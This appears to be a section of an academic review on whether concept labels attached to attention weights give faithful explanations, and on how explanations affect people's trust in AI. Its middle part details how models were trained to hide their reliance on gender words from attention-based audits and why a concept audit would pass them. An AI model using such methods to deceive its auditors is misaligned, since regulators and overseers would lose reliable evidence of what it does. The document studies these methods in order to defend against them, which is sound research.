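Most people who read "the model linked aspirin to bleeding" cannot run the experiments that would test this claim, so they have to judge it by whether it makes sense. Sun adds utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their aim, to the qualities of plausibility and faithfulness. Concept labels can make an unfaithful explanation more plausible and useful without making it any more faithful.

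### What concept labels do for readers

In *KW-ATTN*, Jang, Bang and colleagues (2021) tested whether concepts help people understand a text classifier. Their classifier attends to words and to broader concepts from UMLS or BabelNet, a large network of general concepts. Each position has a weight $\alpha$, which sets how much it counts, and a number $p$, which splits that weight between the concept ($\alpha p$) and the word ($\alpha(1-p)$). If the position of "football" has a weight of 0.4 and $p$ is 0.75, the concept "sport" gets 0.3 and the word gets 0.1.

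For the human study, Jang and colleagues chose 200 texts from Yahoo Answers that both their classifier and an ordinary one with attention over words had classified correctly. Crowdworkers saw the predicted topic and a short list of the most attended items, such as "php as a(n) free_software". They said whether they would assign that topic based on the list, and how confident they were. Five workers judged each list.

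| Items in the list | Workers who agreed, of 5 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six words, from the ordinary classifier | 4.70 | 4.15 |
| Six words with their concepts | 4.82 | 4.40 |
| Three words with their concepts | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Six items, each a word or its concept | 4.74 | 4.22 |

Adding concepts to the words raised confidence by 0.25 points with six words and by 0.16 with three. Both gains were statistically significant but small. The concepts may not account for all of the gains, because the words shown without them came from a different classifier. In the paper's example, the ordinary classifier's list includes "yields" and "built", while the list shown with concepts includes "php" and "ide", which are better clues to a computing topic even without the concepts.

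Jang and colleagues left out texts that the classifiers got wrong because they considered interpretability hard to assess in those cases. The study therefore cannot show whether concepts would also have made people more confident in wrong topics.

Jang and colleagues trained KW-ATTN with the concepts, so their result supports the claim that concept labels are useful to readers, but not that labels an analyst attaches to an unmodified model are faithful. It also doesn't establish that KW-ATTN's own explanations are faithful, because Jang and colleagues assumed that attention can explain predictions. When they added concepts to BERT and trained the whole model on the Yahoo task, its F1 was 0.695, compared with 0.698 without concepts. Such a model could display concepts with large weights even though it performs about as well without them.

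### Explanations that sound like a clinician's

*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani et al., 2023) describes another model with concepts built in. The system, PSAT, looks for signs of depression in Reddit posts. It has nine attention blocks, one for each question in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

They object to post-hoc concept matching because the concepts take no part in the model's reasoning, so the explanation "could simply be epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product that affects nothing. The objection is sound, but it also applies to part of their method. To explain a prediction, they match the attended words to questionnaire concepts with similar vectors and then have GPT-3.5 turn the matches into text, but neither step affects PSAT's prediction.

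Five psychology faculty members wrote explanations for 15 posts, and software compared their wording with PSAT's. PSAT's explanations scored higher for analytic language and slightly higher for similarity to the questionnaire's concepts (0.350 against the experts' 0.346). Dalal and colleagues conclude that the content of PSAT's explanations is at least as good as that of the human ones. These measures cannot support that conclusion, because they cover only style and closeness to the concepts PSAT was built around. The paper reports no ratings by clinicians, and its authors call for further study of whether users accept the explanations.

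Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason to distrust such measures. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of whether an explanation looks right. They also argue against using human-provided correct answers, because a method must explain a model's mistakes too. Suppose a model wrongly blames the allergy drug loratadine for a patient's bleeding. A faithful explanation might have to report a link that no medical repository contains, and a measure of similarity to the repository would give it a low score.

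Choosing attention heads because they match UMLS creates the same problem. The selected heads will tend to produce medically sensible explanations even when the model reached its answer in some other way.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately produced models with misleading attention weights. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and trained the models to give those words little attention. If $a$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, training adds the penalty

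$$R=-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

to the usual measure of error, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a total weight of 0.5 costs 0.69, while a weight of 0.01 costs only 0.01. Nothing in the penalty discourages the model from using the words in other ways.

In the main task, a model classifies the person in a short biography as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The forbidden words are those that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr.". Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians in the data to make gender a useful clue. The table gives accuracy and the attention on gender words, in percent, with $\lambda=1$ for the penalised models. The simplest model applies attention directly to word vectors, without first mixing information between words.

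| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | below 0.01 |
| BERT, average of heads | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | below 0.001 |
| BERT, highest head | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.4 | below 0.001 |

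The penalised models were more accurate than models that never saw the gender words, which suggests that they still used those words. The gap is only two or three points, but a second task gives stronger evidence. The models had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers had labelled using only the pronouns. A BiLSTM was right 63.3% of the time without pronouns and every time with pronouns and the penalty, even though it gave the pronouns less than a millionth of one percent of its attention.

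The method did not always work. In one task, every word of a film review was forbidden, and the only other text was an unrelated Wikipedia sentence. The penalty lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy at judging the review from 76.9% to 61.0% but barely changed BERT's.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models kept using words that received little attention. The BiLSTM had moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the remaining attention weights on pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. The word-vector model could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had made the vectors of the gender words much longer, which offset their small weights.

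Value-weighted attention could reveal the longer vectors, but not the information the BiLSTM had moved, because that information reaches the attention layer in the vectors of other words.

### Why an audit by concept would pass them

Suppose an auditor links "she", "her" and "Ms." to the concept "gender" and adds up their attention weights. Gender words make up 6.5% of the words in the biographies. In the ordinary BiLSTM they receive 50.3% of the attention, an enrichment ratio of about 7.7, so the auditor would suspect bias. In the penalised BiLSTM the ratio is below 0.002, so the model would pass the audit.

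A better concept linker would not help, because every word it could add to the total has almost no attention weight. Checking each head separately would not help either, because Pruthi and colleagues anticipated that check and trained one version of BERT with a penalty on whichever head gave gender words the most attention.

The auditor could instead replace "Ms." with "Mr.", change the pronouns to match, and count how many predictions change. This tests whether the model uses gender and requires no assumptions about where the model stores that information.

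Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the displays would mislead people. They showed three graduate students who did not know about the research 50 highlighted biographies from each of three BiLSTMs: an ordinary one, one trained with the penalty, and one trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method. All three models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

| Model | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust in the highlights, from 1 to 4 |
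|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| With penalty | 0% | 2.67 |
| Adversarial | 0% | 1.00 |

The students did not trust the adversarial model, which usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. They trusted the penalised model almost as much as the ordinary one, and it still highlighted words that seem relevant to the prediction, such as "medicine".

Three students are too few to estimate how often such displays would mislead others. The instructions described the highlighted words as those thought to be responsible for the prediction, so the students were told to read attention as an explanation. Their answers agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because they only checked whether a gender word was highlighted. Still, an auditor without other evidence would have to read the display the same way.

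### Deception and ordinary training

Researchers trained these models to hide their use of gender, so the experiments show that attention can mislead but not whether it does after ordinary training. Pruthi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an ordinary model's attention gives any insight. Their ordinary models provide some evidence that it does, since the BiLSTM gave half its attention to gender words and the students suspected bias.

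Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, so they consider counterexamples like this one unproductive. That view is reasonable for a developer who trained the model and knows its objective. But a regulator inspecting a company's model does not know how the company trained it, and the company may have a reason to hide something. One easy and effective way to cheat is enough to make attention unsafe as the regulator's only evidence.

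Ordinary models also mix information between words and have value vectors of different lengths, so ordinary training could hide some of a concept's influence by accident. These experiments do not show how often that happens.

### How explanations affect reliance

A concept-linked explanation would usually be a short, fluent sentence. Recent studies of chatbots show how people respond to such text, although the explanations in these studies give reasons for an answer rather than describe attention.

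In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. The table shows how often participants agreed with the system.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
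| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources alone lowered agreement with wrong ones. Without sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. However, they agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

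*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such increase when people could easily check the evidence. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and could open two supporting documents for each claim. Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. But 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one, so the explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. Someone who reads a concept-linked explanation can check the model's answer against the patient's note, but the note contains no evidence about how the model reached that answer.

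In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants science and mathematics problems that they could rarely solve alone. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The last column below follows from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
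|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear-cut. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 2 to 5 points, which could be chance with about 100 wrong answers per group. Accepted answers were most likely to be wrong when people saw no explanation. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against. A concept-linked explanation could similarly list other concepts that fit the same attention weights.

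In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study design, with help from a model that highlighted the words it attended to most. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts rated the highlights at about 3 at best and the model's stated probability above 4. The ratings also depended on how attention was displayed. For systematic reviews, it scored 2.58 when shown as background colour and 1.75 when shown as bars under the words. Both displays showed weights from the same model, so this difference cannot reflect how faithful the weights were.

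None of these studies tested repository concepts attached to attention after training. Pruthi and colleagues' models would suit such a test because researchers know these models use gender. Readers could see concept labels for an ordinary model and a penalised one, on right and wrong predictions. If readers trusted both models' labels equally, the labels would be convincing whether or not they were faithful.
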